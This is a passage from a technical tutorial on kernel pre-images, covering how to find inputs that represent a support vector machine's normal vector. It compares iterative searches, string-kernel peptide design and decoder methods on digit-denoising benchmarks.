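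captured fraction = (f(z) − b)² / (‖w‖² k(z, z))

The squared cosine of the angle between w and φ(z) lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only if w is an exact multiple of φ(z). *Kernel PCA speed-up* (Hoffmann, 2005) uses the same quantity, without dividing by the constant ‖w‖², to choose inputs that can replace a long sum of images. If the coefficient β of φ(z) is negative, z represents the negative class.

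More than one input can have a captured fraction of 1. In the one-variable example with f(x) = x²/2 − 1, every input except 0 does, because the feature space has only one dimension.

For a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z) is 1 for every input, so the fraction depends on z only through f(z) − b. The best single pre-image of w is then the input whose score is farthest from b. Abrahamsen and Hansen make the equivalent point for kernel PCA in *Input Space Regularization Stabilizes Pre-Images for Kernel PCA De-Noising*. With kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, minimizing the distance to the target gives the same answer as maximizing the cosine of the angle to it.

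Searching for a pre-image of a Gaussian-kernel classifier's hyperplane yields the input that the classifier scores most extremely. This input can be worth seeing, but it is generally far from the boundary and may not resemble a typical member of the class.

In the two-point example, ‖w‖² is 2.31 and b is 0. The training input x = 1 has score 1, so it captures 1/2.31, or 43%, of ‖w‖². The score peaks at 1.03 near x = 1.2, which captures 46%, the maximum for any input. The peak is slightly to the right of the positive example because moving away from −1 reduces the negative bump's contribution.

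The input −1.2 captures the same 46%, with a negative β. If the positive bump were slightly taller than the negative one, 1.2 would be the only best input, and if it were slightly shorter, −1.2 would be. So a tiny change in the classifier can move the best input from one class to the other, which violates the third condition for a well-posed problem.

The best input also depends on the bandwidth. As c shrinks, the two bumps stop overlapping and the fraction approaches one half. With c = 200, the best input is near x = 10, ten times as far out as the training data, and the fraction is only 37%. A wide kernel makes f almost a straight line around the data, so the score keeps rising well beyond them.

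In the four-point example, scaling changes the answer completely. Without it, the squared distance from w to φ(z) is

1/2 − 2z₁z₂ + (1 + z₁² + z₂²)²

which is smallest at the origin, where it is 3/2. The origin is on the decision boundary, and its image is perpendicular to w, so it captures nothing. It is even a worse approximation than the zero vector, whose squared distance from w is only 1/2.

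With scaling, the captured fraction is

2z₁²z₂² / (1 + z₁² + z₂²)²

This is 2/9, or 22%, at each of the four training points. It rises outward along a diagonal, to 45% at (3, 3) and 49.5% at (10, 10), but never reaches one half, because |z₁z₂| is at most half of z₁² + z₂². So there is no best input, and a search would continue outward until it met its stopping rule.

For large inputs, the constant and linear coordinates of the image become negligible next to the quadratic ones. Along the diagonal, the product coordinate √2 z₁z₂ makes up half of the remaining squared length, and z₁² and z₂² make up the other half. No single input can have a nonzero product coordinate without also having nonzero squares. A user can keep a search from moving toward ever larger inputs by restricting it to inputs of the same length as the training data. The four training points, two from each class, then tie for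 best.

### Running the test on a trained classifier

A single input usually captures less of w as the number of support vectors grows. Suppose a Gaussian classifier has m support vectors with equal coefficients α, spaced so far apart relative to the bandwidth that their images are nearly orthogonal. Then ‖w‖² is about mα², while f − b is about ±α at each support vector and no larger in magnitude elsewhere. The best single input therefore captures about α²/(mα²) = 1/m of ‖w‖². With 100 support vectors that is 1%, and a picture of that input would show almost nothing about the rest of w.

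Real classifiers differ from this case in both respects, so we need to compute the fraction. The steps use only the support vectors and their coefficients, which scikit-learn stores in `dual_coef_` as the products αᵢyᵢ.

1. Compute ‖w‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ yᵢyⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).
2. Compute the captured fraction at every support vector. The largest value is a floor, since the best input captures at least that much.
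3. Compute the same double sum over the positive support vectors alone, and then over the negative ones alone. If the kernel is never negative, the larger of the two sums divided by ‖w‖² is a ceiling.

The ceiling follows from writing w = w₊ − w₋, where w₊ is the weighted sum of the positive support vectors' images and w₋ is the corresponding sum for the negative class. If the kernel is never negative, as with Gaussian kernels and polynomial kernels of even degree, φ(z) has a nonnegative inner product with both. Any similarity between z and the negative class therefore only reduces z's match with w, so a representative of the positive class can capture at most ‖w₊‖²/‖w‖². The same argument applies to the negative class with the signs reversed. In the four-point example, the floor is 22%, the ceiling is 62.5%, and the actual limit is 50%.

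The following table gives the results for the two-point example and three idealized Gaussian classifiers. In these three, inputs from different classes have similarity 0, and the coefficients are equal within each class.

| Classifier | Floor (best support vector) | Best input | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point example | 43% | 46% | 58% |
| 50 support vectors per class, all with similarity 0 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
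| 50 per class, similarity 0.5 within each class | 25.5% | about 50% | 50% |
| 1 positive and 9 negative, all with similarity 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For the third classifier, the best input is close to the average of one class. It captures almost twice as much of the normal vector as any support vector does, because it is moderately similar to all 50 members of that class. If the inputs were pictures of digits, though, such an average would probably look blurred and unlike anything a person would write.

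In the last classifier, a single input represents w well. The coefficients in each class must have the same total, so the one positive support vector has a coefficient nine times as large as each of the nine negative ones. Its squared coefficient accounts for 90% of ‖w‖², while no negative input accounts for more than about 1%. A classifier that separates one compact group from a scattered background can resemble this case, and the single input then represents the compact group.

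A user can also work out what a given captured fraction guarantees. Suppose we replace w with βφ(z) and leave b unchanged. For a Gaussian kernel, this changes the score of any input by at most

‖w‖ √(1 − captured fraction)

Correctly classified training inputs on or outside the margin have scores with an absolute value of at least 1, so they all keep their labels if the bound on the change in score is below 1. With 1 positive and 9 negative support vectors, ‖w‖² is 3.6 and the bound is 0.6, so one input is enough to reproduce the labels of the training data.

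In the two-point example the bound is 1.12, so there is no such guarantee, and the replacement fails. The new decision function is a single positive bump, which labels the whole line positive. Lowering b enough to make x = −1 negative again would also make inputs far to the right negative. No single bump with a threshold can reproduce the original classifier, which labels every x above 0 as positive.

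When the lower and upper bounds are far apart, finding out how much the best input captures requires a search, and the difficulty of that search depends on the shape of the function being searched. *Theoretical insights on the pre-image resolution in machine learning* (Honeine, 2024) derives sufficient conditions for the pre-image problem to be convex or nonconvex, for both distance-based and inner-product kernels. In a convex problem, an input that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

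With a Gaussian kernel, this holds only locally, even in the easiest case. If the target is the image of a single input, the squared distance to it is convex only within √(c/2) of that input, which is 1 unit when c = 2. Farther away, the function flattens but still decreases toward the input. The normal vector is harder because its score function combines positive and negative bumps, which can create many peaks and valleys. A search that starts at one support vector may therefore stop at a local peak and miss a higher one.

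## Searching for the input that best matches the normal vector

When w has no exact pre-image, a user can start from a guess z and improve it step by step. The quantity to reduce is the squared distance between φ(z) and w. Expanding the square gives

‖φ(z) − w‖² = k(z, z) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k(z, xᵢ) + ‖w‖²

The middle sum equals f(z) − b and the last term doesn't depend on z, so evaluating a candidate z requires only f(z) and k(z, z). With a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z) is always 1, so the best match is the z that maximizes the score function f.

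### Gradient ascent

For a Gaussian kernel, the slope of f at z is

∇f(z) = (2/c) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k(z, xᵢ)(xᵢ − z)

Gradient ascent repeats the update z ← z + η∇f(z), where η is a step size the user chooses. In each update, positive support vectors move z toward themselves and negative ones move it away, with more weight on those near z.

In the two-point example with c = 2 and η = 0.5, a search from x = 1 goes to 1.16, 1.19 and then 1.20, where f peaks. A search from 0, on the decision boundary, goes to 0.70 and 1.10 and ends at the same peak. From 5, the first step is shorter than 0.001 because f is almost flat there. Any search that starts to the left of −1.20 keeps moving left, because f is negative there and rises toward 0 as x decreases.

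The objective is not convex, so Honeine and Richard recommend running gradient methods many times from different starting values, in the hope that one of the local optima is usable.

### The fixed-point iteration

Mika and colleagues avoid choosing a step size. At a peak the slope is zero, and rearranging ∇f(z) = 0 puts z alone on one side. Their method computes the other side at the current guess and uses the result as the next guess:

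z ← Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k(z, xᵢ) xᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k(z, xᵢ)

In their setting the coefficients come from kernel PCA, but the formula is the same for any weighted sum of images. The new guess combines training inputs with weights that sum to 1. It lies among the training inputs if all the weights are positive, but negative weights can put it outside them.

Comparing the two updates shows that the fixed-point iteration is gradient ascent with the step size

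η = c / (2(f(z) − b))

The steps are therefore shorter where the match is better. Where f(z) is below b, the step size is negative and the search goes downhill.

### Results in denoising

Mika and colleagues first tested the iteration on artificial data. They placed eleven centers at random in a ten-dimensional cube and scattered 100 training points and 33 test points around each, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For each test point, they projected its image onto the leading kernel principal components, computed a pre-image and measured the squared distance from the pre-image to the point's center. They repeated this with linear PCA.

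With σ = 0.05, the mean error of linear PCA was 2,058 times as large as that of kernel PCA when both used one component, and 92 times as large when both used nine. With σ = 0.8, the ratio was between 1.2 and 2.4. Linear PCA had the lower error in only one of the 45 settings, by 1%. The largest ratios come from data that suit kernel PCA unusually well. Linear PCA needs at least ten directions to represent eleven tight clusters, while kernel PCA only has to move each point to the right cluster. The target in feature space is then close to a single bump, which is the only kind of vector that has a pre-image.

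The second test used 16 × 16 pixel scans of handwritten digits from the USPS collection, with 300 training and 50 test examples of each digit. One version of the test set had added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. The other had speckle noise, which gave each pixel a 40% chance of turning black or white. With the best number of components for each method, kernel PCA's squared error was lower than linear PCA's by a factor of 1.6 on the Gaussian noise and 1.2 on the speckle. Kernel PCA used 512 components for the Gaussian noise and 256 for the speckle, while linear PCA used 32.

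On clean digits, by contrast, linear PCA reproduced the originals more accurately than kernel PCA once it used more than about ten components. For one test image, a 3, adding components made the linear reconstruction look more like that particular 3, while the kernel reconstruction looked like what Mika and colleagues call a more prototypical "three". This is expected, because the iteration returns a blend of training images. Blending helps with noise because it averages out whatever is peculiar to one image. But it may also remove a peculiarity that matters when inspecting a classifier, such as a stray mark in a few training images that the classifier relies on.

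Mika and colleagues also computed pre-images of the principal components themselves. This case is closer to w than denoising is, because a component, like w, does not correspond to an original input. The pre-images of the first few components were almost identical to the linear components, except for their signs. The pictures show that the iteration can return something recognizable for such a vector, but not how well the result represents the vector, because there was no correct answer to compare it with.

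Later results with the method have been mixed. Honeine and Richard tried it on noisy 28 × 28 pixel images of digits and found it unsuitable even after 10,000 iterations, which took up to an hour. In 2026, N'konzi and Klus still described it as prone to numerical instability and sensitive to the starting point.

### What goes wrong with a classifier's normal vector

For a classifier, the denominator of the iteration is f(z) − b. In the two-point example b is 0 and the iteration simplifies to

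z ← coth(2z/c)

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ)/(eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ). With c = 2 this is z ← coth(z). Starting at x = 1, the guesses are 1.31, 1.16 and 1.22, and they settle at 1.20. There the positive training input has weight 1.10 and the negative one −0.10, so the blend lies slightly beyond the positive input.

The iteration is undefined at z = 0, which is the decision boundary, because the denominator is zero there. The same thing happens at the boundary of any classifier whose b is close to 0. Starting near the boundary can also fail. From z = 0.01, the next guess is 100, where both kernel values are so small that double-precision arithmetic rounds them to zero, and the following step is 0/0.

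The exact iteration converges to −1.20 from any negative start, because the negative step size moves it toward the lowest point of f. That input is the worst match of all by plain distance. The squared distance from w is 5.4 there, compared with 1.25 at 1.20 and 2.3 for the zero vector. A user who allows negative multiples of φ(z) can still use −1.20 as a representative of the negative class.

In denoising, a user can avoid the problem by starting at the noisy input. Mika and colleagues point out that the denominator at that point equals the squared length of the projected image, which is positive. For w, any input with a score above b gives a positive denominator, but the denominator may not stay positive after the first step.

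The bandwidth causes a different problem. The table shows the iteration from x = 1 for three values of c. The last column gives the factor by which each step multiplies the remaining error once the guess nears its final value.

| c | First three guesses | Final value | Error factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31, 1.16, 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 4.08, 1.30, 3.19 | 2.09 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 100, 1.31, 76 | 10.0 | 0.993 |

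At c = 8 the answer is already more than twice as far from the boundary as the training input. By the search's measure, this move is an improvement, since it raises the captured fraction from 20% to 40%. At c = 200 the guesses jump back and forth across the answer, and halving the error takes about 100 steps.

The same drift can occur in other support vector machines with wide kernels. The coefficients αᵢyᵢ sum to zero, and all the similarities near the data are almost equal, so the denominator is nearly zero and the steps are long. Expanding the exponentials for large c shows that the best input lies about √(c/2) from the data, in the direction of v = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ. (If v is zero, as it is for the four-point data, the expansion needs another term.) Because the bandwidth determines this distance, a user can compare √(c/2) with the typical distance of the training inputs from their mean before interpreting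 the answer.

Denoising does not have this problem. In the version of kernel PCA that Abrahamsen and Hansen use, the coefficients sum to 1, so as the kernel widens, the denominator tends to 1 and the iteration returns an ordinary weighted sum of training inputs. Good behavior with wide kernels in denoising is therefore not evidence that the iteration will behave well on w.

Narrow kernels cause problems in both settings. When c is small enough, each positive support vector lies under its own peak, so a search that starts at one hardly moves and returns almost the same training input.

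With polynomial kernels, the search can fail even though every step is well defined. Honeine and Richard give the iteration for the kernel (1 + x·x′)ᴰ:

z ← Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ [(1 + z·xᵢ)/(1 + z·z)]ᴰ⁻¹ xᵢ

In the four-point example, the update becomes z ← (z₂, z₁)/(2(1 + ‖z‖²)). Starting from the training input (1, 1), it gives (0.17, 0.17), (0.08, 0.08) and (0.04, 0.04), and converges to the origin. The origin is the closest input by plain distance, but it captures none of w. Maximizing the captured fraction over inputs of a fixed length avoids this problem.

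### Better starting points and a different optimizer

The simplest precaution is to run the search from every positive support vector and keep the result with the highest score. With 1,000 support vectors, half of them positive, and 50 steps per search, this takes about 25 million kernel evaluations. An ordinary computer can handle that unless the inputs are very large.

*KPCA denoising and the pre-image problem revisited* (Teixeira, Tomé and colleagues, 2008) starts the search from the average of the S training inputs whose images in feature space have the largest inner products with the target. This was meant to keep the first denominator from being small or negative. On noisy USPS digits, the mean signal-to-noise ratio after the iteration was 4.52, 4.53 and 4.41 decibels for S = 1, 10 and 100, compared with 2.32 for the noisy digits, so the choice of S hardly mattered. The starting point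 for S = 10 already had a ratio of 4.80 decibels, so the iteration made it slightly worse on this measure. On recordings of brain activity, the iteration converged much faster from the new starting point than from random ones.

For a classifier, the inner product of φ(xᵢ) with w is f(xᵢ) − b, so the corresponding starting point is the average of the highest-scoring training inputs. Averaging is risky when a class has several separate parts. In the four-point data, the two positive inputs average to the origin, which is on the decision boundary. Starting from the single highest-scoring input avoids this problem.

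Restarting the iteration from new points does not always work. In *Resilient Approximation of Kernel Classifiers*, Suttorp and Igel ran it on the normal vectors of trained support vector machines, and then on what remained of each vector after subtracting the inputs already found. Their classifiers separated spam from other email, handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and winning from losing positions in Connect Four. On all three tasks, the iteration got stuck before finding the number of inputs they wanted, despite repeated restarts.

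They replaced it with Rprop, a form of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each partial derivative. Each input variable has its own step size, which grows by a factor of 1.2 while the sign stays the same and halves when the sign changes. Rprop worked on every task, and three ways of choosing the starting inputs gave almost the same results. Their objective is the square of f(z) − b, so a solution can represent either class.

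Rprop avoids both problems that made the other methods fail in the two-point example, because it never divides by f(z) − b and takes reasonably sized steps even where f is nearly flat. Since Suttorp and Igel worked with classifiers, their result is more relevant to w than any of the denoising experiments. Rprop does not address the drift, though, because a better optimizer only finds the distant peak more reliably.

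### Penalties that keep the answer near the data

Abrahamsen and Hansen change the objective itself. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference input x₀, and maximize

2(f(z) − b) − λ‖z − x₀‖²

written here for a classifier. The corresponding iteration is

z ← [(2/c) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k(z, xᵢ) xᵢ + λx₀] / [(2/c)(f(z) − b) + λ]

In their denoising experiments, x₀ was the noisy image. They used 100 training and 100 test examples of each of the digits 0, 2, 4 and 9, and set λ to 0.001. To measure stability, they started each version of the iteration from 40 randomly chosen training images for every test image and computed the average distance between its 40 results. With small c, the results of the ordinary iteration differed widely, while those of the penalized version stayed close together.

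The penalty made little difference to the zeros and nines, which the ordinary iteration already handled well. Some twos and fours that came out blurred without the penalty came out as the correct digit with it. The penalty also left slightly more noise, as one would expect, since it keeps the result close to a noisy image.

A normal vector has no such reference, so the user has to supply one, such as a support vector or the mean of a class. λ also has a large effect on the answer. In the two-point example with c = 8 and x₀ = 1, the search ends at 2.09 without a penalty, at 1.95 with λ = 0.1 and at 1.45 with λ = 1. The value 0.001 from the digit experiments would change almost nothing. A user who reports a penalized pre-image should also report λ and x₀, because the answer partly depends on these choices.

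The penalty also doesn't automatically prevent the breakdown. The new denominator is zero wherever f(z) − b = −λc/2. With c = 2 and λ = 1, this happens at x = −1, a training input. To rule it out, λ has to be larger than 2/c times the largest value of b − f(z), so here it must exceed 1.03. With λ = 1.1, a search that starts at −1.2 first jumps to about 34. All the kernel values are negligible there, so the next step returns to x₀ = 1, and the search settles at 1.12.

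### Strings and graphs

All these methods move z by small amounts, which is impossible when the inputs are sequences of letters. A string kernel compares two sequences by the short substrings they share, and finding a pre-image means choosing among whole sequences. *Improved design and screening of high bioactivity peptides for drug discovery* (2013) notes that this problem is NP-hard for several kernels, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

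An efficient exact method exists for one family of string kernels. Giguère, Laviolette and colleagues (2015) used it to design peptides, short chains of amino acids, in *Machine Learning Assisted Design of Highly Active Peptides for Drug Discovery*. Their kernel compares substrings of up to k letters and gives more weight to pairs with similar positions and chemical properties. The model predicts a peptide's numerical activity instead of a class, but its score is again the inner product of φ(x) with a weighted sum of training images. Finding the highest-scoring peptide is therefore the same kind of search as maximizing f(z) − b.

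The method depends on the score being a sum of contributions from substrings, each of which depends only on the substring and its position.

1. For each position in the peptide, draw one node for every possible substring of k letters.
2. Connect a node to a node at the next position if the two substrings overlap in k − 1 letters. With k = 2, WK connects to KR.
3. Give each connection a length equal to what the new substring adds to the score at that position.
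4. Find the longest path from the first position to the last.

Each path through the graph spells one peptide, and the path's length is that peptide's score. The algorithm works through the positions in order and keeps only the longest path to each node. There are about 3 × 10¹⁹ peptides of 15 amino acids, but with k = 2 the graph has only 104,800 connections. An extension of the algorithm also lists the next-best peptides in order.

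Giguère and colleagues trained the model on 101 antimicrobial peptides of this length, whose measured activity averaged 0.39 and reached 0.82 on a logarithmic scale. The highest-scoring peptide had a predicted activity of 1.09. From the 1,000 highest-scoring peptides, they picked three that differed from each other in at least four amino acids. They then measured how much of each was needed to stop two species of bacteria from growing, so lower values in the table are better.

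| Peptide | Origin | *E. coli* (μg/ml) | *S. aureus* (μg/ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWKWWKRLRRLFLLV | Designed, highest score of all | 16 | 16 |
| WWKRWKKLRRIFLML | Designed | 4 | 4 |
| WWKRWKRIRRIFMMV | Designed | 4 | 8 |
| YWKKWKKLRRIFMLV | Designed, second round | 2 | 8 |
| GWRLIKKILRVFKGL | Training set, most active | 4 | 4 |
| KWKLFKGIRAVLKVL | Training set, among the two most active | 4 | 8 |
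| KWKLFLGILAVLKVL | Control with poor activity | > 32 | > 32 |

Two of the first three designs equaled the best training peptides. The design that the model scored highest was the weakest. Giguère and colleagues traced its failure to poor solubility in water and screened for solubility in a second round. That round produced a peptide more active against *E. coli* than any of the training peptides they tested, though not against *S. aureus*.

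This test used few peptides, but it illustrates a general risk of searching for the highest-scoring input. The search returns whichever input scores highest, even if it has a flaw the model cannot detect.

For interpretation, the list of top peptides may be more useful than the single best one. Giguère and colleagues plotted which amino acids occur at each position among the top 1,000, and described the resulting motif as a property of the model. To test it, they trained a second model on 1,000 random peptides labeled by the first. The second model's motif recovered the whole pattern of the first, although nearly all of the random peptides had low activity. With only 100 random peptides, the motif still had the right chemical type of amino acid at 12 of the 15 positions. The motif can therefore persist after retraining on different data, but only the laboratory test addresses whether it also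 holds for real peptides.

The problem of images with different lengths also arises with string kernels. For example, under a kernel that counts shared pairs of adjacent letters, the image of AAAAA has length 4 because the pair AA occurs four times, while the image of ABCDE has length 2. A search for the highest score therefore favors repetitive strings. In *On the String Kernel Pre-Image Problem with Applications in Drug Discovery*, Giguère, Rolland and colleagues (2014) divide the score by the length of the image. Among strings with a positive score, maximizing this ratio is equivalent to maximizing the captured fraction.

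The longest-path method no longer works after this division, because the length of the image depends on how all the substrings in a peptide relate to each other. A branch and bound algorithm replaces it. The algorithm fixes the last few letters and computes an upper limit for all strings with that ending by dividing the highest possible score by a lower limit on the image's length. If this upper limit is below the value of the best string found so far, the algorithm discards all strings with that ending.

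On the antimicrobial peptides, both searches ranked the same peptide first, and their top 1,000 lists shared about 70% of their entries. The kernel mainly counted substrings that matched in nearly the same position, which keeps the lengths of the images similar. When Giguère and colleagues made the kernel ignore position, the search without the division returned FKKIFKKIFKF, which is mostly FKK repeated. The search with the division returned WKKIFKKIWKFRVFK, which shares many substrings with the most active training peptides.

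Kernels also exist for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. A graph has no first and last position, so the longest-path method doesn't apply directly, and an arbitrary set of atoms and bonds may not be a possible molecule. A user can still score every graph in an existing library, or start from a high-scoring graph and try single changes to its atoms and bonds, checking that each result is valid. Neither approach guarantees the best match, but both return a valid graph.

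## Computing a pre-image by linear algebra or a learned map

An iterative search must be rerun for every target and may stop at a local maximum. Each training input xᵢ, however, is a known pre-image of its own image φ(xᵢ). Several methods use these pairs to compute pre-images of other vectors in feature space, by solving linear equations or fitting a regression. Most of the evidence on these methods, as on iterative search, comes from denoising rather than from classifiers.

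### Locating an input from its distances

A satellite receiver can work out its position from its distances to several satellites. Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, find a pre-image in much the same way, with training inputs in place of the satellites. For a target vector ψ in feature space, the steps are:

1. Compute the distance δᵢ from ψ to the image of each training input, which takes only kernel values.
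2. Keep the training inputs with the nearest images. Kwok and Tsang use ten.
3. Convert each δᵢ into a distance dᵢ in input space. With a Gaussian kernel, dᵢ² = −c ln(1 − δᵢ²/2).
4. Find the input z whose distances to the ten neighbors best match the dᵢ.

The last step needs only linear algebra. If we measure positions from the center of the ten neighbors, expanding ‖z − xᵢ‖² = dᵢ² gives

2 z·xᵢ = ‖z‖² + ‖xᵢ‖² − dᵢ²

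The unknown ‖z‖² is the same in all ten equations, so subtracting their average from each one removes it. The resulting equations are linear in z. They are usually slightly inconsistent because no exact pre-image exists, so least squares is used to find the z that fits them best.

The conversion in step 3 requires a kernel whose value determines the distance or the inner product between two inputs. Gaussian kernels and polynomial kernels of odd degree qualify, but polynomial kernels of even degree do not.

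On noisy USPS digits with a Gaussian kernel, the distance method gave cleaner pictures and higher signal-to-noise ratios than the fixed-point iteration. With a polynomial kernel, the iteration never converged, even after repeated restarts, while the distance method still gave reasonable pictures. Kwok and Tsang used the clean originals to choose the number of components, so a user who has only noisy images should expect somewhat worse results.

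Kwok and Tsang also grouped 3,000 digits into ten clusters in feature space and computed a pre-image for the center of each cluster. This is closer to the problem of finding a pre-image for w, since a cluster center is an average of many images. The pre-images looked better than plain pixel averages, but Kwok and Tsang warn that the pre-image of a center can fall outside the data.

### Matching inner products

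Honeine and Richard avoid distances altogether in *A closed-form solution for the pre-image problem in kernel-based machines* (2011). They construct coordinates in feature space such that the inner product of two training inputs' coordinates is as close as possible to the inner product of the inputs themselves. They then compute the target's coordinates and look for the input z that has the matching inner products with the training inputs. For a target ψ = Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ), the result is

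z = (XXᵀ)⁻¹X(XᵀX − ηK⁻¹)a

where the columns of X are the training inputs, K is the kernel matrix, a is the list of coefficients and η is a small penalty. The formula requires K and XXᵀ to have inverses but is otherwise the same for every kernel.

Setting η = 0 makes it much simpler. The inverse cancels, leaving

z = Σ aᵢxᵢ

which is the target with each image replaced by the input it came from. The kernel then affects the answer only through the coefficients. In Honeine and Richard's test on noisy digits η was 10⁻⁹. The closed form took 1.5 seconds, compared with 5 minutes for the distance method and up to an hour for the fixed-point iteration. They judged its pictures the best of the three, but by eye and on only ten images.

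### Learning the map by regression

Bakır and colleagues treat the known pairs as training data for an ordinary prediction problem.

1. Run kernel PCA on the training inputs, which gives each image φ(xᵢ) a finite list of coordinates.
2. Fit a function that predicts each input variable, such as one pixel, from these coordinates. Bakır and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on complexity. It needs a second kernel, which can differ from the first.
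3. Compute the coordinates of the target and apply the fitted function.

After the fit, each new pre-image takes one evaluation of the function. The scikit-learn documentation example *Kernel PCA* turns this method on with `fit_inverse_transform=True` and sets the penalty with `alpha`. The commercial package SAS also offers this method, according to its *Kernel Principal Component Analysis Action Set*.

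In their digit experiment, Bakır and colleagues trained on 100 clean USPS digits and denoised 100 noisy ones. The mean squared error was 29.2 for the learned map, 31.6 for a numerical search and 13.8 for linear PCA. Linear PCA had the lowest error but failed visually, while the learned map's digits looked at least as good as those from the search. Some of the kernel PCA results were clean pictures of the wrong digit, which would mislead someone inspecting a classifier more than a blurred picture of the right digit.

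Regression also works for strings, where there is no gradient. Bakır and colleagues generated pairs of strings of equal length, 10 to 20 symbols long, and trained a model to predict the second string from the first. The model predicts a vector in the feature space of the output strings. A learned map then predicts each output symbol from that vector and the three input symbols around the same position. Its best symbol error rate was 16.2%, compared with 24.3% for a nearest-neighbor method that used only the three input symbols. Since the output had the same length as the input, the map did not have to determine the length, as it would when finding a string to represent w.

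Like any regression, the map is reliable only near its training data. Bakır and colleagues warn that it can fail on linear combinations of images that lie far from the training images, and w is such a combination. In their preliminary experiments on compressing sums of images into fewer terms, the map appeared to perform worse than the older search methods.

### A decoder from the reproducing property

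The reconstruction method of N'konzi and Klus, a decoder, rests on the identity ⟨φ(x), πⱼ⟩ = xⱼ, where πⱼ is the coordinate function for variable j. Each kernel principal component is a weighted sum of images, so taking its inner product with the coordinate functions replaces every image with the corresponding input. This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Run kernel PCA and keep the coefficients that define each component.
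2. For each component, form the same weighted sum of the training inputs, after subtracting their mean x̄.
3. For a target with coordinates t₁, …, t_q, multiply each of these sums by its coordinate, add the results and add x̄.

The procedure does not require choosing a second kernel. With a linear kernel, it exactly reproduces the ordinary PCA reconstruction, which most other pre-image methods do not guarantee. It requires vector inputs, so it does not apply to strings or graphs.

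N'konzi and Klus also prove that, for any kernel, no other map of the form "x̄ plus a linear function of the coordinates" has a smaller squared error on the training inputs. The decoder is therefore the best linear fit, whereas the kernel ridge regression used by Bakır and colleagues can fit a curved relationship.

### The error bound and Gaussian kernels

When no exact pre-image exists, the decoder's output x̂ generally differs from the input ŷ whose image is closest to the target. N'konzi and Klus bound the difference by

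‖ŷ − x̂‖² ≤ ‖ε‖² (‖π₁‖² + … + ‖π_d‖²)

where ‖ε‖ is the distance from the image of ŷ to the target. In the feature space of the four-point example, each coordinate function has squared length 1/2. The factor in parentheses is then 1, so the two answers differ by no more than ‖ε‖.

The bound gives no information with a Gaussian kernel, although N'konzi and Klus describe it as independent of the kernel's structure. The coordinate functions are not in the Gaussian feature space, so they have no finite length there and the right-hand side is infinite. Limiting the inputs to a bounded region does not help, because functions in this space are so smooth that their values on any small region determine them everywhere. A function that equaled x₁ on the region would therefore equal x₁ everywhere, which is impossible because functions in this space are bounded.

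The coordinate functions don't belong to the feature space of a Gaussian kernel, so N'konzi and Klus justify the decoder by approximating them with functions that do. This is enough to derive the formula but not the bound, because the norms of the approximating functions grow without limit as the approximation improves.

The two answers can be far apart. For example, with one variable and c = 2, the nearest image to the target 0.99φ(0) + 0.01φ(1000) is φ(0), only 0.014 away in feature space, so an ideal search returns 0. The decoder returns 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1000 = 10. If we replace 1000 with 1,000,000, that distance stays the same, but the decoder returns 10,000.

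So for Gaussian kernels the case for the decoder rests on its least-squares property and on experiments.

### Benchmarks on digits and photographs

N'konzi and Klus compared the decoder with the learned regression and the closed form on USPS digits, using 2,000 training and 1,000 test images. The table gives the mean squared error with 50 components. Noise is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel.

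| Kernel | Noise | Learned regression | Closed form | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.35 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.062 | 0.042 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.30 | 130,000 | 0.0062 |
| Cosine | 0.5 | 0.37 | 4.5 | 0.041 |

The learned regression was clearly the most accurate on clean digits with a Gaussian kernel, and the results were almost the same with a cubic polynomial kernel. The regression's advantage over the decoder disappeared with more noise.

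The learned map probably failed with the linear kernel because the regression had no constant term. N'konzi and Klus used scikit-learn's version, which uses the same kernel for kernel PCA and for the regression. With a linear kernel, such a regression always predicts the zero input when all the coordinates are zero, but the correct prediction there is the average digit. Subtracting the mean from the inputs before the fit and adding it back to the predictions could avoid this. The failure is therefore stronger evidence of a limitation in this implementation than of a problem with learned maps in general.

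The closed form's huge error with the cosine kernel probably arises because the formula needs the inverse of the kernel matrix. This kernel compares only the directions of two inputs, and for pictures of 256 pixels its feature space has 256 dimensions, so the kernel matrix of 2,000 training images has no inverse.

The Gaussian kernel in this benchmark was very wide, with c = 3,200. USPS pixels range from −1 to 1, so the squared distance between two clean images is at most 1,024, and their similarity never falls below 0.73. Kernel PCA then behaves much like linear PCA, and the decoder was slightly more accurate with the linear kernel on clean digits. The USPS results are therefore weak evidence about narrower kernels.

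N'konzi and Klus tested a much narrower one, with c = 0.1, on points from two nested circles with radii 1 and 0.3. The learned regression placed some points from one circle on the other, and changing the penalty alone did not fix this. The decoder kept the circles apart. The scikit-learn example uses the same kind of data and the same bandwidth, but its text describes the differences between the original and reconstructed points as small. If the circles are a classifier's two classes, however, placing a point on the other circle moves it to the wrong class.

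The decoder also ran 160 times as fast as the learned regression and 94 times as fast as the closed form with 2,000 training and 2,000 test images. Its speed advantage over the learned regression grew with the training set, from 29 times as fast with 500 images to 845 times as fast with 4,000.

In *Uncertainty in Directional Representations, Preimages of Kernel Transformations and Applications*, Ji (2025) compared the fixed-point iteration, scikit-learn's learned regression and a hybrid method on handwritten digits, small photographs and house numbers. The hybrid method estimates the target's kernel values and then uses them to average the training inputs. The iteration beat the learned regression by an average of 3.7 decibels in signal-to-noise ratio and 0.13 in correlation with the original image, across 48 combinations of data, kernel, noise and number of components. In N'konzi and Klus's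 denoising test, by contrast, the iteration did worse than both the learned regression and the decoder.

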